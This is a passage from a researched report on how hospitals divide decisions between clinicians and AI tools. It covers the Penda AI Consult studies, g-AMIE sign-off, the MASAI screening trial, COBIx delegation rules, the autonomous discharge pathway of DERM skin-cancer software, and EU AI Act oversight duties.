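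In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than clinicians without it. They avoided about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The clinicians also learned from the tool. The share of their visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45% to 35%, but stayed at 45–50% among clinicians without access.

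Installing the software alone did not produce these results. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see them, and the 4% reduction in treatment errors could have been due to chance. Penda then fixed delays in the display, appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers on unresolved red alerts. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group.

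Korom and colleagues describe the tool as preserving clinicians' autonomy. Formally it does, since anyone can dismiss an alert, but clinicians are less free to do so when a manager tracks dismissals. This would matter less if the alerts were nearly always right. Physician raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red rating for treatment, so in about a third of those visits the clinician may have had good reason to disregard the alert. A hospital that copies Penda's ranking should therefore separate justified dismissals from careless ones before it shows anyone a score.

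Green ratings need as much caution, because they are weak evidence that the plan is sound. The raters found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended with a green rating for treatment. The software also uses only what the clinician types. It could not have helped in three of the twelve safety incidents that staff reported during the study, because the clinician had not entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete.

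The study has other limits:

- The raters judged notes, not patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look better than it was. When two raters scored the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair.
- Visits took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0.
- Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 40% answered.
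- An infant with low oxygen died after the software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and reassessment. This happened in the first month, when alerts did not display reliably and Penda did not yet log acknowledgements, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.
- OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

#### The randomised trial

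In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial of whether better notes and plans would improve patients' health. The trial ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

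Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The two groups' patients were unevenly spread across clinics, so adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians matters. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range of 45% lower to 8% higher. This is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, and the trial was too small to confirm a modest one.

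The tool did improve the written record. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both about 70% higher when clinicians used the tool. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay in the earlier study may not be inherent to the arrangement.

In a review of 1,000 red alerts, experts considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. Automatic compliance would have put all of the good advice into practice, but also 42 pieces of poor advice.

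Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, so their trial tests it under routine conditions, without new encouragement like that which preceded the larger effects in the 2025 study. The trial also began four days after that study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool. Penda's clinics also had regular audits and peer review, which left less room for improvement. A hospital can reasonably adopt a background check to improve recorded diagnoses and plans, but it has no good basis yet for promising patients that they will recover more often.

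### A plan or order prepared for sign-off

In the fourth arrangement, the AI does most of the preparatory work and a clinician approves, edits or rejects the result. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of AMIE built for this purpose (the "g" stands for guardrails). It may take a patient's history but may not give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient.

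A case goes through these steps:

1. The patient chats with g-AMIE, which asks about symptoms and history, forms a list of possible diagnoses without revealing it, and asks further questions to tell them apart.
2. A second AI component screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice.
3. g-AMIE summarises the conversation for the patient to correct, and explains that a physician will review it.
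4. The system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
5. A physician opens the case in a separate interface, the "clinician cockpit", with the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. They can edit the note and the message, and then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight, because the physician reviews the case after the conversation. The patient gets an unhurried interview, and the physician does not have to be free when the patient is.

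The researchers tested g-AMIE with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario went to g-AMIE, one of 20 physicians with no more than about five years' experience, and one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The human groups interviewed the actors by text under the same ban on individual advice and wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

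| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations free of individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (automated rating) | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after physician review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The comparison favours the AI because its developers designed the workflow around it, while the clinicians had no training in that workflow and do not normally interview patients by text or withhold their opinion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work and employs everyone who wrote the paper. The results suggest that g-AMIE can do this job well, but they are a poor guide to how nurse practitioners or physicians perform in their own clinics.

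Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. If the 7% of cases that physicians did not accept each needed a full consultation afterwards, 100 patients would take about as much physician time as 67 consultations. That is a worthwhile saving, but much smaller than one might expect when the AI conducts the interview. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes also took slightly longer than reviewing the human groups' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were wordier. In interviews, physicians described the editing as mentally demanding.

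Physician review improved quality less than one might expect. Physicians' edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93% of g-AMIE's scenarios and made it worse in 22%. The independent panel thought that physicians had not edited the message appropriately in 43%. Reviewers were consistently able to correct details that g-AMIE had made up, though, and their edits improved the advice on follow-up. The scenarios did not specify a clinic, so the reviewers and the panel may also have made different assumptions about which tests were available. Even so, a hospital that adds a sign-off should not assume that it improves the plan. The hospital can check by keeping both the draft and the edited version and having someone compare a sample.

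Two details of the design would need work before real use. The cockpit let physicians only send the message or arrange a follow-up, but they also wanted to phone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance. The ban on individual advice was also hard to apply. When three raters labelled over 1,300 turns from earlier AI conversations, their agreement on which contained such advice was 80%. A clinic using this arrangement should therefore write down examples of what the AI may and may not say.

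The Boston study tested AMIE with real patients, but it did not test delayed sign-off. AMIE told patients the possible diagnoses itself, while a physician watched every chat by screen-sharing and could stop it. None of the 100 chats needed stopping, although supervisors made clarifications or corrections in three, one of them because AMIE had described a past operation as a future one. Live supervision protects the patient quickly, but it occupies a physician for the whole conversation, so it no longer saves physician time as asynchronous review does. Alan Health, a telehealth platform, takes a middle course. Its doctors must rate each chatbot reply within 15 minutes, according to Vedadi and colleagues. A randomised study in virtual care across the United States, with the provider Included Health, may provide larger-scale evidence. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual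 clinical consultations* lists that study as ongoing.

### When the system carries out several steps

In a g-AMIE case, the patient has only had a conversation before a physician reviews the case and approves one note and one message. An agent that orders tests, reads the results and orders more has already affected the patient by the time it proposes a treatment, and a physician who approves its final plan has not thereby approved the earlier steps.

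A test case for Decision2Care, the order-drafting system described earlier, shows why it matters that a reviewer can see the system's intermediate steps. The patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after gallbladder removal. From the history alone, the system assigned a probability of 0.89 to cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder) and 0.05 to pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs). The probability of embolism, the correct diagnosis, rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer who saw only the final answer would have found nothing wrong, but one who saw the first step could have pointed out that the gallbladder was gone and perhaps asked for the chest scan sooner.

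If a hospital let a similar agent order tests live, instead of replaying old records, the reviewer would need to see three things on one screen. The first is what the agent has already done, including orders still waiting in another department's queue. The second is what it plans to do next and which results would change the plan, so that the reviewer can strike out a step before it happens. The third is which steps can't be undone. In this case they would include injecting contrast dye for the scan and giving the first dose of a blood thinner, which is risky so soon after surgery. They can also include administrative steps such as cancelling an appointment, because the slot is hard to get back once another patient has taken it.

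It makes sense to require approval just before each of these points. Between them, the agent can carry out reversible steps if the hospital has decided to delegate those; otherwise it should only prepare them. Requiring approval for every step would satisfy a strict reading of A2, but a reviewer who gets 15 requests for one patient will soon start approving them without reading them carefully. If the hospital can't keep the number of requests manageable, the agent is doing too much for this arrangement.

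Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany about agentic AI. The interviewees expected to hand over actions but keep the responsibility, and to take on new work in monitoring, verification and handling exceptions. These are mostly expectations, not measurements, but they point to a staffing cost that is easy to leave out of a business case, because the hospital has to roster someone to be available for the whole run.

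#### What the record should contain

A transcript of the agent's actions helps, but a language model's explanation of its own decision may omit the findings that produced it. Decision2Care avoids this by answering fixed questions with probabilities instead of text. According to *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, the system's log records the question, the evidence, the probability of each option, and the rule that turned the probabilities into an action, such as ordering a test if its probability reaches 0.5.

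Because the log keeps the patient information as it stood at each point, a reviewer can ask the same question again or remove a result and rerun the case. When the researchers removed two pancreatic enzyme tests, the system's accuracy in patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points, but removing the imaging reports made no difference. They also traced four confident but wrong decisions to a single imaging report each. A hospital needs this kind of information after an incident, and a written explanation alone may not provide it.

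The log covers the software's part of the decision. For a live deployment, the hospital would have to add the human part and the effects on the patient:

- the version of the software and the permissions it had at the time;
- each action it sent, when it took effect, and whether it failed or someone reversed it;
- what the reviewer could see on the screen when they approved a step, and how long they had it open;
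- who approved, changed or rejected the step, and their reason for any change;
- any request for help that went unanswered.

Such a record is far too long to read during a shift. Decision2Care answered 233 questions per case on average. The reviewer needs a one-screen summary of the run, with the full log available for disputes and audits.

### Matching the arrangement to the conditions

None of these studies compared the four arrangements, so a hospital has to base its choice partly on its own workflow. The table shows when each is a sensible first choice.

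| Arrangement | Time | Stakes | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output from the start | Too little for two readings | Low, or high where delay is the main danger | A clinician who can check the output against the patient |
| Output after the clinician's judgement | Enough for an unaided reading and a second look | High, with errors that are hard to notice later | Clinicians able to judge the case alone |
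| Background check | Short visits, with the alert arriving before anyone acts | Mixed, with occasional serious errors | Few seniors on site, and a team to adjust thresholds and study ignored alerts |
| Plan for sign-off | The patient can safely wait for an answer | Moderate, with emergencies sent elsewhere | Experienced reviewers with protected time and a way to reach the patient |
| Sign-off of a multi-step agent | Enough to pause before every point of no return | High only if all steps between approvals are reversible | A named reviewer available for the whole run, and cover if they are called away |

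## Arrangements in which the AI decides some cases

When a clinician decides every case, obvious cases take up time that difficult ones need. A hospital can instead let software decide some cases. The most cautious version leaves every result to a clinician and lets the software decide only how much human attention each case gets.

### One reader or two: the Swedish mammography trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could identify the mammograms that need two readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers,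 Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the full results, including cancers that appeared later.

The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10, and the score determined what happened next:

- Up to 9: one radiologist read the images.
- 10: two radiologists read them. This applied to 7.2% of examinations.
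- The highest-scoring 1% or so: two radiologists read them, with instructions to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.
- No score, usually because the software had failed: the examination went to standard double reading.

Radiologists saw the score from the start, but they had instructions to turn on the AI's marks around suspicious spots only after reading the images themselves.

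About 92% of the women in the AI group therefore had one reader instead of two, and nobody approved that choice case by case. On Liu and Liu's scale, assigning the readers is a bounded delegated action (A3), while advising on whom to recall is A1. The radiologists used their freedom to disagree with that advice, recalling only 39% of the women in the highest-risk group.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
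|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| False alarms | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They matter because a higher detection rate can come from finding tumours that would never have caused harm. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the trial shows that the AI procedure is not much worse on this measure, but does not show that it prevents interval cancers. Radiologists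 did 44% fewer readings with AI.

The AI also highlighted suspicious spots, so nobody can tell how much of the extra detection came from the routing. The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country with low recall rates. Programmes in Denmark and Germany also found more cancers with AI without recalling more women, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, but neither result comes from a randomised trial. A US clinic should not expect the same saving, because screening there has only one reader (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026, *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*).

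### Delegation criteria

In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose going further by dividing the cases within one task among three pathways. In the AI-only pathway, the software's output is the final decision. In the clinician-only pathway, the software makes no prediction. In the third, the clinician sees the prediction and the reasons for it, then decides. Written rules, called delegation criteria, determine which pathway each case follows.

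Jia and colleagues list six factors for writing the rules and apply them to COBIx, a tool that analyses digital slides of biopsies from the colon and rectum. These biopsies make up about 10% of the tissue samples that laboratories receive, and 30–40% of the biopsies are normal. COBIx classes each slide as normal or puts it in one of four abnormal categories, based on whether it shows a tumour or precursor rather than other disease, and whether the case is urgent.

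| Factor | Question for the hospital and developer | Answer for COBIx |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Exactly which inputs, outputs and patients does the tool cover? | Slides with one standard stain, from adults' colon and rectal biopsies |
| Clinical context | What do clinicians know that the tool does not? | The endoscopy report and any history of a transplant |
| Criticality | Which outputs matter most if they are wrong? | A false "normal", so a pathologist sees anything with high-risk features |
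| AI confidence | Does a higher score really mean fewer errors? | Only confident "normal" results can skip the pathologist |
| AI failure modes | Which in-scope cases does the tool tend to get wrong? | If it proves poor at a particular infection, suspicion of that infection sends the slide to a pathologist |
| Human failure modes | Where do people tend to go wrong? | Little used, because pathologists' errors vary and are poorly documented |

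The team considers the type of task first, because some tasks are unsuitable for any AI-only pathway. Image reading is a better candidate than intensive care, where a patient's condition can change from hour to hour. The other five factors have no fixed order, and the team may need to revisit each one several times. Jia and colleagues expect developers and clinicians to write the rules together and to review them whenever the software changes.

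#### Three slides

Suppose a biopsy arrives from a woman of 50 with a change in bowel habit, whose endoscopist saw a healthy colon. The AI system COBIx checks that the slide is in focus and unfolded, and that it contains enough of the right tissue. It then measures features such as glands and cell nuclei and classifies the slide as normal, with a confidence above the hospital's threshold. Because the endoscopy was also normal, the system issues the report without a pathologist. If the endoscopist had seen an inflamed patch, the same slide would have gone to a pathologist, because one of the two findings might be wrong.

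The second slide contains a small area of high-grade dysplasia, abnormal cells that can turn into cancer. COBIx has deliberately strict cut-offs for such features, so even a small area puts the slide in the urgent tumour category. The slide moves up the queue, and a pathologist reads it with the prediction on screen. It does not go down the AI-only pathway, even at high confidence, because the result will lead to treatment.

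The third patient had a stem cell transplant and now has diarrhoea. The likely worry is graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the patient's own tissue. The disease is too rare for COBIx to have learned to recognise, so the slide should go to a pathologist with no AI prediction. A rule that routes slides this way relies on the medical history rather than the image, so it cannot work if the request form mentions only "diarrhoea". A hospital that adopts the rule has to make the transplant question compulsory on the form or have the system check the patient's record.

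COBIx's AI-only pathway is a proposal, and Jia and colleagues report no results from live use. Two of them co-founded Histofy, a company that works on AI for pathology. The workflow is most useful as an example of how detailed such rules need to be.

### Why a confidence score is a poor criterion by itself

Many earlier designs relied mainly on the AI's confidence in its own output. CoDoC, one that Jia and colleagues discuss, accepts the AI's prediction when the confidence score is high enough and otherwise leaves the case to a clinician. This is attractive because a hospital has to set only one threshold.

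The first problem is that the confidence score can be unreliable. A well-calibrated score of 0.9 means that the tool is right in 90% of cases with that score, but neural networks tend to be overconfident, sometimes on inputs unlike anything in their training data. Researchers have not agreed on the best way to calculate confidence. The tool could give the transplant patient's slide a score of 0.98 for "normal" because it has no category for what is wrong. Decision2Care was similarly confident that the patient with no gallbladder had gallbladder inflammation.

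Even an accurate confidence score would measure only how often the tool is wrong, not how much harm its errors do. Suppose a laboratory lets the software report 3,000 slides a year as normal, and 99% of these reports are right. If the 30 errors are all missed cases of mild inflammation, the laboratory might accept them in exchange for faster results. It would not accept 30 missed cancers, though the confidence scores could be the same in both cases.

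Confidence is still useful as one criterion among several. Jia and colleagues cite a retrospective breast-screening study in which the AI settled cases it was confident were normal and warned radiologists who overlooked a lesion it was confident about. Sensitivity was 2.6% higher and specificity 1.0% higher than for unaided radiologists, although raising one usually lowers the other. Which cases the AI settled depended on its finding as well as its confidence score, since it settled only normal cases.

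### Ruling out disease in scans and eye photographs

In rule-out, the AI settles only the cases it confidently classifies as negative. This suits tasks in which most cases are normal and a specialist will examine the rest anyway. Jia and colleagues describe a proposal to do this for chest X-rays. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for prostate MRI. The model sorts scans into confident negatives, less certain negatives and likely significant cancers. Its output is the final diagnosis for the confident negatives, and radiologists read all the other scans. The paper cites a 12.5% reduction in radiologists' workload from this kind of triage, but it is a legal analysis of a hypothetical deployment and offers no evidence on how many cancers such a system would miss.

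In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting the image. Trained staff in a primary care clinic take the photographs, and the software returns one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in 12 months. In the study behind the authorisation, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, the software detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of those without it. The authorisation excluded people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, and those who had already had certain eye treatments. The FDA has since cleared competitors, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, and the US has had a billing code for this kind of automated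 reading since 2021.

Such a product would reduce the workload at the hypothetical rural clinic, whose ophthalmologist has one eight-hour day a fortnight for 600 photographs. If 10% of the patients have disease that needs referral, software with that accuracy would refer about 52 of those 60 patients and raise a false alarm for about 54 others. The ophthalmologist could read those 106 photographs in a little over five hours. But the software would miss about eight people with disease each fortnight, and most would wait a year for their next photograph. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to patients now. If the current backlog means that many of the 600 photographs are never read, the software would probably protect more people's sight than it endangers. If a remote reading service could look at every photograph for a price the clinic can afford, the case for using the software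 is much weaker.

### DERM and the second read

The largest deployment in the National Health Service (NHS) in England is for skin cancer. DERM, from the London company Skin Analytics, assesses lesions that GPs have referred as suspected cancer. Trained staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens on a smartphone. The software labels the lesion as a type of cancer, a pre-cancer or benign, and uses the most serious label if the features fit more than one. A dermatologist reviews every cancer or pre-cancer label. If the label is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with written advice on what changes to watch for.

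Hospitals can run this last step in two ways. With a "second read", a dermatologist looks at the images before the patient is discharged, so the software only recommends discharge. In autonomous use, patients with a benign label are discharged without that check, which crosses the delegation boundary from A2 to A3.

#### The evidence for removing it

NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, at first proposed only more research. But in May 2025, its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions referred to* recommended DERM, with or without a second read, for three years while the company gathers more evidence. The committee had two kinds of evidence for autonomous use.

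In one study, DERM alone detected 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists reviewing images detected 97.0%. In another, DERM detected 96.0% and dermatologists who saw the patient in person detected 93.8%. Neither study tested whether the two were equivalent, but the ranges of uncertainty overlapped, and the committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. The company also supplied data on almost 86,000 lesions from NHS services, with a sensitivity of 97%, but only about 27,700 of those lesions had a known final outcome and had been assessed with a recent version of the software.

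The other evidence concerned capacity. At two NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals), second readers overturned 40–50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. If most of those patients did not have cancer, the second read takes up a dermatologist's time twice, for the check and for the appointment. When the company's own dermatologist does the second read, it also adds £17 to the basic price of £30.

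However, NICE had an estimate that a second read would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so 10,000 referrals would include about 600 cancers. DERM alone would miss about 30 of them, compared with about 12 with a second read.

*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more recent company monitoring puts DERM's sensitivity at about 98% without the check. In the same monitoring, DERM was right 99.5% of the time when it ruled out cancer, but a hospital that discharged every referred patient unseen would be right 94% of the time. Stanciuc also cites a white paper for NHS England that gives a fairer comparison. Dermatologists who ruled out melanoma in person were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for DERM at a similar rate of disease.

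#### The conditions

NICE and NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* attach several conditions and recommendations:

- Patients receive information and give consent before DERM analyses their images.
- A hospital new to DERM considers starting with a second read, and can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". (Utah's prescribing pilots also start with full review.)
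- Patients with black or brown skin have a second read throughout the three years.
- Hospitals monitor accuracy regularly and collect data on workload, delays and disagreements, both with and without a second read.
- The company tells NICE about new safety concerns and significant changes to the software. NICE may withdraw its guidance if the evidence does not arrive.

DERM also has exclusions that work like delegation criteria. It does not assess lesions on the palms, soles, nails or mucous membranes, or lesions obscured by hair. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible for reasons like these.

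The condition on skin colour exists because one study included nobody with black skin, and in the other only 1% of participants had black skin. Company data on brown and black skin showed no missed cancers, but the numbers were small. Skin Analytics argues that clinicians are also less accurate with these patients. If so, the second read may protect them less than NICE hopes. A second read is still sensible while nobody knows how the software performs on these patients, because two imperfect checks with different weaknesses are likely to miss fewer cancers than one.

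"Local confidence" is the weakest condition because it has no numerical threshold. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging* (2025) suggests using the second read for an agreed number of cases, but does not specify how many or what results would justify stopping. In March 2026, NICE reclassified a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists working from images as helpful rather than essential evidence. It left its recommendations unchanged, and data on workload and on darker skin remain essential.

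#### What a second read caught at one hospital

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a trust in north-west England, from November 2024. A dermatologist checked every discharge the software proposed. The checks covered 311 lesions that DERM had diagnosed. The dermatologists agreed to discharge 231 and sent 80 to be seen in person. Four of the 80 were cancers that DERM had labelled benign: one squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and three basal cell carcinomas, which rarely do.

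Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature. The reviewers' doubts led to 80 extra appointments, which revealed four cancers, or one in 20. Urgent NHS referrals for suspected cancer reveal about one in 17, so it is hard to call the extra appointments a waste of capacity. This comparison supports the conclusion more strongly than the small number of cancers suggests. However, the study covers only three months at one hospital, and different reviewers might send back many more healthy patients to find the same four cancers.

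DERM had labelled three more cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as a common pre-cancer. Dermatologists found them because this trust sends all lesions with that label to a clinic. A trust that gave such lesions low priority would have found the melanoma later, even with the same software. Each trust's rule for handling a label therefore needs as much scrutiny as the label's accuracy.

Autonomous use is still spreading. In October 2026 Skin Analytics announced a three-year rollout of DERM to all 18 trusts in NHS England's South East region. Stanciuc reports that the rollout will cover another 9 million people. Twenty-five trusts already used DERM. The company expects the region to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment and to free 13,500 consultant hours a year. NHS England's current advice to move to autonomous use dates from December 2025, according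 to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*.

### Objections to letting the AI decide alone

Clinicians also miss serious findings, which is the usual reply to critics whose main worry is that AI will miss rare, serious ones a person would have caught. Standard double reading in the Swedish trial missed about a quarter of the cancers. In Earnshaw and colleagues' biopsied lesions, DERM flagged 95.3% of cancers, while dermatologists gave cancer as their first-choice diagnosis in only 88.5%, although they had been worried enough to biopsy every lesion. An AI-only pathway should therefore only have to match the care patients would otherwise get.

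But this reply leaves out two differences between software errors and human ones. Dermatologists' habits vary between the 18 trusts, whereas a model that misses one kind of lesion will miss it at all of them. Software errors are also harder to discover. Patients discharged by the software don't have biopsies, so a missed cancer comes to light only if the patient returns, perhaps to a different hospital. A hospital can keep giving a random sample of AI-only cases a second read, but this is a slow way to find rare errors. If 600 sampled discharges contain no cancer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%. Checking all discharged patients against the national cancer registry, which NICE lists as a possible source of data, would find more missed cancers, though only after some delay.

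The mix of patients can also change after approval. GPs may refer more harmless lesions once they know that a quick check is available, and NICE wants data on referral rates. This could hide a decline in the tool's performance. Suppose that 6% of referrals are cancers, and that DERM detects 98% of these and correctly clears 42% of the rest, a figure from the company's economic model. Then 99.7% of its discharges would be correct. If the share of cancers fell to 3% and DERM's sensitivity dropped to 95%, 99.6% of its discharges would still be correct, but the proportion of cancers missed would have risen from 2% to 5%. Hospitals should therefore track sensitivity separately, and recheck it whenever referral patterns, cameras or software versions change.

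Loss of context is a more fundamental difficulty, because more training on images will not fix it. In the AI group of the Swedish trial, radiologists recalled 169 women because of symptoms the women had reported, about 15% of all recalls. A system that used only the images could not have acted on those reports. One remedy, used in the COBIx rules, is to make the AI-only pathway depend on a second source of information, such as the endoscopy. This works when someone has already recorded the relevant fact, but not when it comes up only once a clinician meets the patient, as with another suspicious mole on the back. Clinical experts told NICE that dermatologists seldom have time for full-body checks anyway, so patients may lose less in practice than this limitation suggests.

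Context also matters for patients who don't have cancer. DERM recognises only a limited set of benign and pre-cancerous lesions, and clinical experts warned that someone with an inflammatory skin condition might leave the urgent pathway without a diagnosis and join the routine queue. A dermatologist could have diagnosed the condition and started treatment at a first appointment. The urgent clinic would save an appointment, but the patient would still need one in the routine clinic months later. Lay members of the committee also feared that people cleared by AI alone might not accept the result and would go back to their GP.

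Even where none of this happens, AI is likely to save less time than the number of cases removed suggests. Jia and colleagues warn that these tend to be the cases clinicians would have finished fastest. For example, a pathologist might have 35 normal biopsies that take two minutes each and 65 abnormal ones that take eight. If the software reports 25 of the normal ones, the pathologist has 25% fewer cases but only about 8% less work. The remaining caseload is also harder and contains fewer healthy samples, and Jia and colleagues fear that clinicians who rarely see normal tissue will begin to overdiagnose disease. Trainees are most at risk, since they learn on simple cases. A department can protect them by setting aside some of the normal slides for them to read. It can then subtract that reading time from the time saved when deciding whether the AI-only pathway is worthwhile.

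## What law, professional rules and liability require

Before a pathology department lets software such as COBIx report normal biopsies alone, it has to find out whether that is allowed. Laws, the conditions attached to the product and professional rules set minimum requirements, which a hospital must meet even if its staff and patients would all prefer otherwise. Liability seldom forbids an arrangement, but it determines who pays when one goes wrong, which affects what clinicians are willing to do. Many of these rules are changing, so a hospital should note when it last checked them.

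### What the EU AI Act requires of makers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, attaches its main duties to "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, which makes a system, from the deployer, which uses it. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, EU guidance on medical devices warns against equating the deployer with the "user" in device law, meaning the professional or lay person who handles the device. The deployer will usually be the hospital, so the deployer's duties fall on the institution and not on the individual doctor using the system.

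Article 14 covers the provider's side. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people whom the hospital assigns to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
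- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

The provider can build these measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. It does not require a person to approve every output, and it requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify individuals from biometric data. An AI-only pathway can therefore be lawful under Article 14 if people monitor it and can reverse its results or stop it. A hospital may have excellent reasons for wanting a clinician to confirm every case, but it should not tell its staff that Article 14 requires this.

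### What the Act requires of hospitals

The hospital's duties are in Article 26. The text in the European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them;
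- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if normal use may present a risk;
- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

The first two duties do most to limit how a hospital may divide authority. If the manufacturer's instructions require an ophthalmologist to confirm every retinal grade, a clinic that skips the confirmation breaks the law as well as its contract. Where the instructions allow a choice, Article 26 lets the hospital organise its staff as it likes. The second duty rules out naming a reviewer who has no power to stop the system. The Act doesn't define "support", but a clinic would struggle to argue that an ophthalmologist who must review 600 photographs in an eight-hour day has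 enough.

Deployers must tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system only if the system is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, Annex III. That list includes emergency patient triage, but an ordinary image reader is high-risk by a different route, as a medical device. Article 27 likewise requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights only for Annex III systems, although Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, present it as mandatory for healthcare facilities. A hospital should therefore check which route applies before it starts an assessment.

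Breaching the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act.

The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's article, which is a weakness in its division of duties. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, describes this division as asymmetric and argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A manufacturer can warn of automation bias in the manual, but the hospital decides how many cases a reviewer gets per hour, and no article requires the hospital to consider automation bias when it sets that number.

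### When the duties start to apply

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Guides written before then, including Dennstädt and colleagues', give an outdated deadline of August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the current dates.

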